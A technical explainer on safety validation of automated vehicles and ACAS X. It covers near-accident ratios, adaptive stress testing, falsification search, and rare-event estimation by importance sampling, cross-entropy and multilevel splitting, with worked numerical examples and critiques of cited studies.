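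Without that site, the typical error (root mean square) was 5.99 crashes, compared with an average of 4.64 recorded crashes. Predicting the average at every site would have given a smaller error, 4.85, but calculating that average requires crash records. Songchitruksa and Tarko also report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and recorded crashes, which they call very promising, but it falls to about 0.64 if one also leaves out the site with 18 crashes. Their simulations suggest that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from three years of crash counts.

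Liu and colleagues applied the threshold version to simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. One simulator used a standard rule-based model of drivers, and the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, predictions from the learned model fell within the 95 percent interval for recorded crashes at all five sites. When they pooled the same five hours before fitting, the predictions fell within the interval at only three sites. These intervals are wide, and the one for a site with one crash a year was 0.21 to 2.92.

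The rule-based model gave invalid results at four sites and predicted no crashes at the fifth. Its smallest TTCs came in separate clusters instead of a smooth tail, so the assumption of a continuous scale did not hold. Liu and colleagues think this may be because they used the model's default settings instead of calibrating it to each site.

As printed, the final formula behind the learned model's good result multiplies R by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of conflicts beyond the threshold in each period, as it should. At the site with the most crashes, the parameters from the pooled data give an R of about one in 280, and a year contains 1,752 five-hour periods. One such conflict per period would therefore mean about six crashes a year, and 100 would mean about 600, but police recorded 2.67 a year. Unless the printed formula is incomplete, the agreement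 with crash records is partly a coincidence.

Counting simulated crashes directly worked even worse. In five hours, the learned model produced no crashes at three sites, one at a fourth and 27 at the fifth, a rate of more than 47,000 a year. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is that the model's training data contained plenty of conflicts but almost no crashes.

### Accidents that come without warning

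A system that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, rather than braking late, so whether it hits them depends on timing and on what the pedestrian does.

Suppose a pedestrian spends 1.5 seconds in the car's path, the car takes half a second to pass, and neither reacts. They collide if they are there at the same time, which happens for a 2-second range of arrival times. In the one-second ranges just before and after that, they miss each other with a post-encroachment time (PET) under one second. If all arrival times are equally likely, the system has an average of one such near-accident for every accident. The 100-Car study had 11 near-crashes per crash, although it defined near-crashes differently.

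An evaluator could easily overlook even those few. A search for hard braking would find none of them, because the car never braked. If the car and the pedestrian both kept a steady speed, they were never on course to collide, so a search for short TTCs would also miss these cases, and only PET, of the three measures, would reveal them.

Extrapolation doesn't help if the detection failure is rare. Suppose a system fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 and stops well short of all the others. An evaluator who observes 1,000 encounters will probably see the system detect every pedestrian. The stopping margins form a smooth tail that ends far from zero, so extrapolating from them may predict no collisions. The real collisions come from encounters in which the system fails to detect the pedestrian, and the data contain none of these.

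This kind of accident is less common with human drivers, though they can fail to see someone. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides real crashes into four stages: the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds, and collides. In the reconstructed crashes it uses, drivers typically brake harder as the impact approaches. A near-accident can follow the same course, except that the response succeeds. A system that detects nothing skips both awareness and response, so a ratio measured on human drivers is of little use for such a system.

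Evaluators could instead look for near-accidents in perception by recording how far away the system first detects each pedestrian and how often it loses track of one. If a system detects most pedestrians at 60 metres but a few at only 15 metres, the shorter distances indicate how close it comes to failing, even if it always stops in time. These measurements would still miss a failure that has no milder version, such as never recognising people who wear a certain type of clothing.

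### The dispute over fixed accident ratios

The idea of a stable ratio is older than automated driving. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, claimed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. VTTI presents the 100-Car figures as a similar pyramid, with 11 near-crashes and 120 lesser incidents for each crash.

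Critics object that such totals combine events with different causes. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 near-accidents a year while following other cars and 100 with pedestrians. If one in 1,000 of the car-following events and one in 10 of the pedestrian events become crashes, the fleet has 10 crashes of each kind, or 20 a year. An update that halves the car-following events and changes nothing else cuts the total number of near-accidents by almost half, but crashes fall only from 20 to 15. An update that halved the pedestrian events instead would also prevent five crashes, but it would reduce the total number of near-accidents by less than 1%.

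Defenders of the method reply that a ratio can still hold within one type of conflict. The Indiana data, which cover only right-angle conflicts, offer some support. Across the 12 sites, there were 3.6 recorded crashes per 100 short PETs, with a range from 0 to 6.6. With so few crashes per site, chance would produce a spread at least that wide about one time in ten even if the ratio were the same everywhere, so the data are compatible with a constant ratio but don't establish one.

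Other researchers limit their analysis in the same way or let the ratio vary. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* uses PETs from 4,189 lane changes to estimate only lane-change crashes. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* lets the ratio depend on the circumstances and the type of event. It reports reasonable agreement with observed crashes, but its data include only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

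A software update to an automated system may change the ratio of near-accidents to crashes, even within one type of conflict. An update that makes a car brake later but more reliably could increase near-accidents while reducing crashes. One that makes it brake earlier for every pedestrian it detects would reduce near-accidents without protecting the pedestrians it fails to detect. An evaluator who applied the old ratio would conclude that the first update made the car more dangerous and the second made it safer for everyone.

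## Searching a simulator for failures and near-accidents

Because near-accidents show how close a system came to failing, a program can use each result to choose a more dangerous test. In the cut-in example, the results would show the margin shrinking with the gap, so the program would try a shorter gap next.

### The search loop

The program runs the system under test in a simulator and controls disturbances, meaning things in the surroundings that can vary, such as wind, sensor noise or another driver's acceleration at each moment. It treats the system as a black box, using only its behaviour. In each round it chooses a sequence of disturbances, runs the simulation, scores the run, and uses the scores so far to choose the next sequence.

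The score usually falls as the system gets closer to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes miss distance, the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, as the common choice for collisions.

More complicated requirements are harder to score. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A standard score, called robustness, uses the larger of the two margins at each moment. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margins are 1,500 and 50 feet, and the score is 1,500. Reducing the vertical separation to 110 feet increases the danger but doesn't change the score. One remedy is to score the margins separately and decide in each round which one to reduce.

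The score that the search minimizes also has to fall gradually as scenarios get closer to failure. For a failure with no milder version, such as never detecting people in a certain type of clothing, the search does no better than random testing.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. In driving, such a sequence is often too easy to find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so falsification would find a crash for any car, however good.

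A search can instead target the most likely failure, which is the failing sequence x with the highest probability p(x) under a model of how often each disturbance occurs. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses such a model for a car turning left at a junction. Every 0.18 seconds in the model, another driver carries on normally with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01, or speeds up hard with probability 0.001. The remaining probability covers slowing down and changes to the turn signal or the intended turn.

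Suppose two sequences of ten steps both end in a collision. One contains a single hard acceleration and has a probability of 0.001 × 0.976⁹, or about 8 in 10,000. The other contains three moderate accelerations and has a probability of 0.01³ × 0.976⁷, or about 8 in 10 million. The search should return the sequence with the hard acceleration because it is more likely. But Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no real driving data for these probabilities and chose them by hand, so the sequence that is most likely in their model may not be the most likely on real roads.

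### Three families of algorithms

Optimisation algorithms treat a whole sequence of disturbances as one point and search for the point that minimises an objective function. Simulated annealing, for example, randomly changes the current sequence and keeps the change if the objective falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the objective, which helps it escape local minima. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the results, as Moss and colleagues did for the runway detector.

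Tree search builds sequences of disturbances one step at a time and reuses their shared beginnings. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a random target situation, finds the closest situation it has already reached, and tries disturbances that lead from there towards the target. One variant, which works backwards from a crash, helped researchers find rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system.

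Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks a disturbance for each situation, by rewarding disturbances that lead to failures. The table's entries on when each family of methods works are based on Corso and colleagues' survey.

| Family | What the simulator must provide | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A score at the end of each run | Closed simulators that hide their state | The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length |
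| Tree search | Its current state, and a way to return to an earlier one | Situations described by many variables | Long scenarios, and randomness the tester can't control |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually its current state, and the ability to restart and step forward | Long scenarios and simulators with their own randomness | Training takes many runs and can be unstable |

The boundaries aren't strict. Monte Carlo tree search, which the survey lists under reinforcement learning, also builds a tree.

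### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. An adversary, the program that controls the disturbances, plays against the system under test. Lee and colleagues define the game by three things:

- The state s is everything in the simulator at that moment, including the positions of all vehicles and the system's own memory.
- The action x is the disturbance for the next time step, which has probability p(x | s) in that state.
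- The reward is a number the adversary receives after each step, and its aim is to make the total as large as possible.

The reward has three cases:

R = R_E, if the run ends in a failure;

R = −d, if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance;

R = log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, which is the log-probability of the whole sequence. So among runs that end in failure, the one with the largest total reward is the most likely.

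The constant R_E has to be large enough that a crash scores higher than undisturbed traffic. In the left-turn example, the log-probabilities of the crash with one hard acceleration add up to −7.1. Ten steps of undisturbed traffic, with the cars missing by 3 metres, total −3.2. The adversary would therefore score higher by leaving the traffic alone if R_E were zero, but with R_E at 100 the crash scores 92.9. Every failure gets the same R_E, so the method doesn't distinguish a scrape from a fatal collision.

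Lee and colleagues developed the method to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. They had only a compiled program, which hid the system's internal state. The simulator also combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the adversary therefore chose seeds, numbers that fix the output of a random number generator, instead of controlling everything directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

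The search itself is a Monte Carlo tree search over sequences of seeds. At each point in the tree, it either adds a new seed or picks the existing one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n).

Here Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search chose this seed, and c is a constant. Q is higher for seeds that have worked well, and the other term is higher for seeds the search has rarely tried. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the search completes it with random seeds and uses the result to update Q for every seed along the way.

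### What the search found in ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system then in use. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X before RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted it in September 2018. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, whether or not they collide.

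Both aircraft carried ACAS X and started from positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots followed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled the pilots' other actions. The sensors had no noise.

The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 runs for each position. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per position, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

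The 18 percent is the share of starting positions from which at least one of 2,000 runs, most of them steered towards danger, ended in failure, so it is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision with a probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. The share from the search is about 1,000 times higher, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

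In one encounter, ACAS X issued an instruction to climb. During the five-second delay before the pilot responded, the aircraft dropped below the other one, so the pilot climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too late. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they converged horizontally without separating vertically. This happened because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, which can send each aircraft conflicting messages. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, so the search had found a real weakness in the design.

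Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System that failed while the other did not | Failing paths, out of 27,000 | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

They note that the difference agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer. Several of the ten paths from one starting position may be versions of the same encounter, so the number of starting positions is probably a better guide than the number of paths. The comparison also revealed a design trade-off. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, which leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend fast.

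### Turning crash reports into tests

Adaptive stress testing varies events within an existing scenario, but crash reports can supply new scenarios. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, to turn a crash report and its road diagram into a road network and a script for each vehicle's movements. A driving simulator can then run the scenario.

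Such models tend to replace details in the report with what is typical. To counter this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues compare the model's predictions with and without the report. If p is the probability of a word with the report and p₀ is its probability without it, they choose words in proportion to

p × (p / p₀)^0.7.

Suppose the report describes two lanes, but the model, given the report, considers "two" and "four" equally likely. Without the report, it would give "two" a probability of 20 percent and "four" 80 percent. The formula raises the probability of "two" from 50 to about 73 percent.

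They tested the method on 109 crash reports from the US road safety agency NHTSA. It produced "critical" or "high-risk" scenarios in 88.1 percent of cases, compared with 31.2 percent for Omnitester, an earlier generator based on a language model. The figure comes from their own points system:

- 5 points if a collision occurs in more than 30 percent of the instances checked;
- 5 points if the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1 second;
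- 4 points if the post-encroachment time (PET) is below 1.5 seconds;
- 3 points if the vehicles come within 2 metres of each other.

Six points make a scenario high-risk and ten make it critical, so a scenario can be critical without a collision. The TTC formula divides distance by relative speed without checking whether the vehicles are approaching each other. Two cars that pass safely in opposite directions, 1.5 metres apart, could get 8 points. The missing check may explain why Omnitester's average TTC was 0.31 seconds even though its vehicles' closest distance averaged 7.1 metres.

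The 88.1 percent corresponds to 96 of the 109 reports. The paper also gives a success rate of 79.8 percent, or 87 reports, for producing files that run without manual correction, so at least nine of the 96 scenarios presumably needed a repair or another attempt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also attribute the improvement to scripting the vehicles' movements directly, whereas Omnitester used route files.

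None of this measures the risk of a driving system, because every vehicle followed a script. To test one, an evaluator would have to replace a scripted car with the system and run the scenarios again. The system might brake earlier and avoid every crash. Even if it crashed in half the scenarios, the evaluator wouldn't know how often such situations occur in traffic. Crash reports also mostly describe situations where human drivers failed, and an automated system may fail in situations that people handle easily.

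Language models can also run the search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* by Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), one model uses the system's requirements and a description of its environment to write a layout of obstacles, waypoints and goals. A second model criticises the layout, and a simulator scores the revised version. If the result is an edge case, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompts for something new. Hodge and colleagues report finding more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods did, using models that run on a laptop. They argue that language models bring knowledge of the world that reinforcement learning lacks. But judging a scenario plausible doesn't give its probability, which a search for the most likely failure needs.

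### How a search can mislead

Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same failure repeatedly, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). Once the adversary has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one, and the easiest way to do that is often to change the known crash slightly. Adding a reward for runs that differ from earlier ones produced a more diverse set of failures.

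Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer instead try to sample from all failures in proportion to their probability. They first estimate v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure, by working backwards from the crashes. They then choose each disturbance with probability

p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. If v is exact, every run ends in a crash, and likelier crashes come up more often. But v is hard to compute. They describe each vehicle with 900 possible states, which makes 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 590 trillion for five. For five vehicles they therefore solve each pair separately and train a network to combine the answers.

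**Simulator errors.** A search for failures also finds errors in the simulator that make failure easier. In some of the ACAS X encounters, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator did not model this effect. In another encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether real aircraft would ever reach the starting positions. A search may return mostly failures caused by a simulator error, even if the error affects only one run in 10,000 and would barely change the result of random testing.

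Errors can also hide failures. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find any failure that noise would trigger.

The likelihood term lowers the adversary's reward for implausible crashes, but a likely crash can still be one the system under test couldn't avoid. For example, another driver may hit the system's car from behind while it waits at a red light. Some researchers penalise the adversary when other vehicles break traffic rules. Others reward the adversary when the system responds improperly according to RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of rules for safe driving.

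Comparing two systems also helps, because if TCAS avoids a conflict that ACAS X doesn't, the conflict was probably avoidable. This isn't quite proof, since the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge.

The survey describes a similar comparison for systems that rely on cameras. The evaluator searches once with perfect perception and once with the worst possible perception. If the car crashes with perfect perception, better perception would not have prevented the crash. If a scenario is safe with perfect perception but unsafe with the worst, the outcome depends on perception, and a separate program can then search for images that cause the perception errors.

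### What an empty search proves

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a system never fails. Lee and colleagues' search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they say they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The search found more failures when it had more computing time, so with less time, more encounters would have looked safe.

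The evaluator also cannot use the 3/p rule to bound the failure rate, because an adversary's runs are not independent or drawn from the operational distribution. This is true even if many of the runs were much harder than random tests.

The more likely a search is to find a failure that exists, the more it should reassure an evaluator when it finds none. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system has a failure. An empty search lowers that chance to 17 percent if the search would find the failure 80 percent of the time, but only to 44 percent if it would find it 20 percent of the time.

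Evaluators could estimate this detection rate by planting faults in the system, or by searching an earlier version with known failures. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that earlier versions of a learned system tend to fail more often but in related ways. A search that finds these easier-to-find failures may still miss the rarer ones that remain, so the estimate is probably too high.

Measures of diversity show how much of the space the search has tried. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest region without a test. A grid-based version measures how close the tests come to each grid point. If the grid points are gaps of 5, 10 and so on up to 50 metres, and a search tests only gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres, its coverage is 30 percent. A search that concentrates on dangerous scenarios often scores badly on such measures.

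Long scenarios can't be covered fully. In an ACAS X encounter, each of the two pilots can change speed, climb rate and turn rate once a second for up to 50 seconds, which makes up to 300 choices. Even with only two options for each choice, there would be about 10⁹⁰ sequences. The survey mentions another rule, stopping when new tests add little coverage, but a search stuck in one part of the space would also meet that condition.

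The survey describes a system as safe if testers find no failure "after adequate exploration". An evaluator who relies on this criterion has to explain why the exploration was adequate, including the disturbances allowed, the number of runs, and the share of planted faults the search found.

A successful search doesn't provide a failure rate either. Even if the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a billion, a million other failure sequences could be almost as likely, and the system would then fail about once in 1,000 runs.

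## Estimating a rare failure's probability from deliberately biased tests

A search favours dangerous scenarios by an unknown factor, so nobody can convert the failures it finds into a rate. If evaluators instead draw tests at random from a distribution they have chosen, they know how much more often each scenario comes up in testing than in traffic and can correct for it. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

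In traffic, one in 10,000 cut-ins with a closing speed of 6 m/s and braking of 3 m/s² has a gap under 9 metres, and the made-up controller collides in all of those and no others. If an evaluator makes half the tests short-gap cut-ins, those cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the tests as in traffic, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 1,000 tests with 500 collisions, the weighted total is 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

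### The weights and the best sampler

The general method multiplies and divides the failure probability by the chosen distribution q:

θ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The second integral is an average over scenarios drawn from q. The evaluator draws n scenarios from q, runs them, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals θ, as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p. Its variance is

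(1/n) (∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − θ²).

The integral becomes large if q is small at a failure where p is not. The best choice is p restricted to the failure region, which is

q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/θ.

With q*, every run fails and every weight equals θ, so the variance is zero and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains θ, the number the evaluator wants to find, so practical methods approximate q* from test results.

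### How a good sampler reports half the true rate

Suppose a single number, such as the strength of a gust of wind, describes each scenario. The number follows a standard normal distribution p, and the system fails when it exceeds 4.5, which happens with a probability of about 3.4 in a million. Plain sampling, which draws from p, needs about 29 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10 percent of its value.

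An evaluator could instead draw from a normal distribution centred on 4.5, with the same spread. The weight is then

p(x)/q(x) = e^(10.125 − 4.5x).

About half the runs fail, and a failure at exactly 4.5 counts as about 1/25,000 of a failure. The integral in the variance formula is 6.1θ², so the variance is 5.1θ²/n. About 500 runs therefore give the same 10 percent error.

If the system also fails below −4.5, the true rate doubles to 6.8 in a million, but the same sampler draws a value below −4.5 only about once in 10¹⁹ runs. After 500 runs, the evaluator still reports 3.4 in a million, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1.

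The estimate is still unbiased in the technical sense. In a repetition where a run falls below −4.5, that run's weight is at least 15 trillion, which makes up for all the repetitions that gave an estimate of half the rate, but no evaluator will ever see such a repetition. The error bar doesn't reveal the underestimate either, because the evaluator calculates it from the weights of observed failures, so it can't reflect a region that no run has reached.

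Missed failure types are the main danger in importance sampling because a sampler that misses a whole failure type can produce a narrow error bar around the wrong probability. When a sampler is only inefficient, the error bar is usually wide, so the evaluator can see that more runs are needed.

If an evaluator knows about both regions and draws half the runs from around 4.5 and half from around −4.5, about 500 runs again give a 10 percent error. One who knows of only one region can reserve some runs for exploration. If 10 percent of the 500 runs come from a normal distribution centred on zero with three times the usual spread, about three of them should fall below −4.5, and the chance of at least one is about 96 percent. The resulting estimate would be rough, but the evaluator would know that the second region exists. Exploration is harder with hundreds of parameters, because widening all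 of them at once mostly produces traffic that never occurs, and failures in that traffic carry almost no weight in the estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good sampler in rounds. It starts with an ordinary family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current sampler and run them.
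2. Keep the most dangerous share, for example the 10 percent with the smallest margins.
3. Choose the member of the family that best fits those scenarios, after weighting each by p/q.

"Best fits" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the best fit has its mean at the weighted average of the scenarios kept. In the gust example with failures only above 4.5, the most dangerous tenth of ordinary gusts lies above 1.28 and averages about 1.8, so the mean moves to 1.8. The next two rounds move it to about 3.3 and then 4.7. No round depends on drawing a rare scenario by luck, because its target is just the most dangerous tenth of what the current sampler produces.

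A single normal distribution fits badly if failures lie on both sides of a safe region. It may widen to cover both sides and waste runs on the safe region, or drift towards one side and miss the failures on the other. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports the second outcome for a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, and random pushes make it fall in about 20 of every million runs. The cross-entropy sampler pushed in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54 percent too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Getting similar estimates from repeated trials is therefore little evidence that they are accurate.

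### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a family of distributions. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, so a one-in-a-million failure becomes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

For a standard normal gust, the thresholds for these steps are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The evaluator doesn't need to know them in advance. The program draws scenarios from p, runs them, and keeps the 10% closest to failure, which sets the first threshold. It then replaces the discarded scenarios with copies of the survivors and makes small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that takes a scenario back across the threshold, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps common scenarios more frequent than rare ones. These successive changes form a Markov chain, because each depends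 only on the current scenario. The program repeats the selection and the changes until it reaches failures, then multiplies the shares to estimate the failure probability.

This method needs fewer runs because the errors from the separate levels add up to much less than the error of estimating the rare probability directly. With N independent runs at each level, each estimated share of one tenth has a relative variance of 9/N, and the product of six has about 54/N. A 10 percent error then takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, the method takes more runs than this because the copies resemble each other and every small change needs a new run.

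Splitting can also miss failure types. The program discards nine in ten scenarios at the first cut based on their margin, so it may discard scenarios that are close to a sudden failure but have ordinary margins. It can also lose a type by chance: if a type makes up 1 percent of the scenarios at some level and only 45 survive the cut, it has a 64 percent chance of disappearing there, even if it would have caused most of the failures at the last level. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) say in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the number of samples and how well the Markov chain moves between regions limit which failure types the method finds.

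### Two tests of driving policies

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The system under test shared the road with five other vehicles driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic. About 500 numbers described each scenario, including starting positions, speeds and 404 weights of the network that drove the other vehicles. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold.

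Having so many parameters makes the importance weights unstable. If a sampler shifts one normally distributed parameter by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.28. If it shifts 500 independent parameters by that much, the factor is about 10⁵⁴, and one or two runs determine the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore let the sampler move the average of each network weight by at most 0.01. The sampler still learned to box in the system's car and speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 percent.

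They tested two driving policies. For one, which used laser range measurements but no camera, they compared 100,000 biased runs with plain sampling. The table gives dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Method | TTC below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
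| Plain, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The biased runs were more precise for the rarer events but no better for the most common ones. Their estimates were also 12 to 19 percent lower than the long plain run's at three of the four thresholds. The largest gap, at the 0.19-second threshold, is about 2.5 standard errors. It may be chance, but a sampler that seldom draws some of the dangerous scenarios would produce the same pattern.

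The comparison also leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to find the sampler. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the rarest threshold, half that of the biased estimate. Biased sampling did better on the second policy, which drove from camera images. The search took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 biased runs then estimated the rate of the rarest events at 59 ± 18 per million. Plain sampling with 50,000 runs gave 113 ± 46, and would still have been less precise with the 20,000 search runs added. Overall, O'Kelly and colleagues report that biased sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

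A year later, Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial Level 2 driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. Each run lasted up to ten seconds on a motorway with five other vehicles, and the weather varied. They used multilevel splitting to find failures, then trained a normalising flow on those failures to generate more. A normalising flow takes draws from a simple distribution, usually a normal one, and passes them through a series of trained, reversible functions. Because the functions are reversible, a program can calculate the density of any result, which it needs for the weight p/q.

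A run failed if its TTC fell below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with plain sampling. Adding the flow reduced it by a factor of about 100, even though Norden and colleagues gave plain sampling extra runs to match the computation splitting used. Plain sampling was more efficient than splitting for events more common than about one in 1,000.

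They also learned why the system failed. The failures formed four clusters, divided by weather and relative speed. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have exposed this failure.

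The reference value for the comparison came from about 160,000 plain runs, which at a failure rate of one in 10,000 contain only about 16 failures. That is enough to detect an estimate that is off by a factor of three, but not one that has missed a tenth of the failures. The rate also describes a version of OpenPilot without driver monitoring or the radar that most cars using it had.

### Dense reinforcement learning

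*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports the largest speed-up. In its tests, all the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time. At moments that a separate formula marks as critical, one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability set by a neural network. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for every manoeuvre in it. Most of these ratios are exactly 1, so the weights don't become extreme even on long drives.

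Training uses only the critical moments, following Liu and Feng's result that ordinary ones add only noise. In the highway simulations this removed more than 99.7 percent of the time steps. The network receives a reward of zero for a run without a crash, and for a run with a crash it receives

−(p/q) × (p/q_b).

Here q is the sampler being trained and q_b is the sampler that produced the run. The penalty is largest for crashes that q draws too rarely, because these contribute most to the variance.

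Feng and colleagues collected the training runs with a fixed sampler that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1 percent probability. They did this because, when they collected the runs with q itself, the resulting sampler underestimated the crash rate. If q never selects a manoeuvre, the training runs include no resulting crash, and the network never receives the penalty.

The stated speed-up is 1,000 to 100,000 times. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 90 percent confidence interval that extends 30 percent on either side of the estimate.

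| Test | Plain runs | Biased runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulations support a speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,400 times, not counting the runs used to train the sampler. The sampler also worked on a second driving model without retraining, so an evaluator can train it once and use it to test several systems.

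The figure of 100,000 comes entirely from the track tests, in which a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars on closed tracks in Michigan. A simulator sent the virtual cars' positions by radio, and software drew them into the camera images. For these tests, Feng and colleagues replaced their traffic model, built from large sets of recorded driving, with a simplified one, because even the accelerated method would have taken around 10,000 laps with the original model, too many for an academic group. The track results therefore show that the method can run with a real car, but the crash rates are for simplified traffic, and nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to check them.

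Feng and colleagues checked their simulated results for the 400-metre highway test by running 234 million ordinary drives and 3.15 million biased ones. The biased drives crashed 3.2 times in 1,000 and the ordinary drives 1.6 times in 10 million, and the two rates agreed after weighting. They also compared each type of crash, from sideswipes to head-on collisions. But at that rate, 234 million ordinary drives contain only about 37 crashes, so a type that accounts for 5 percent of crashes would appear about twice, too rarely for the check to reveal that the biased tests had missed it.

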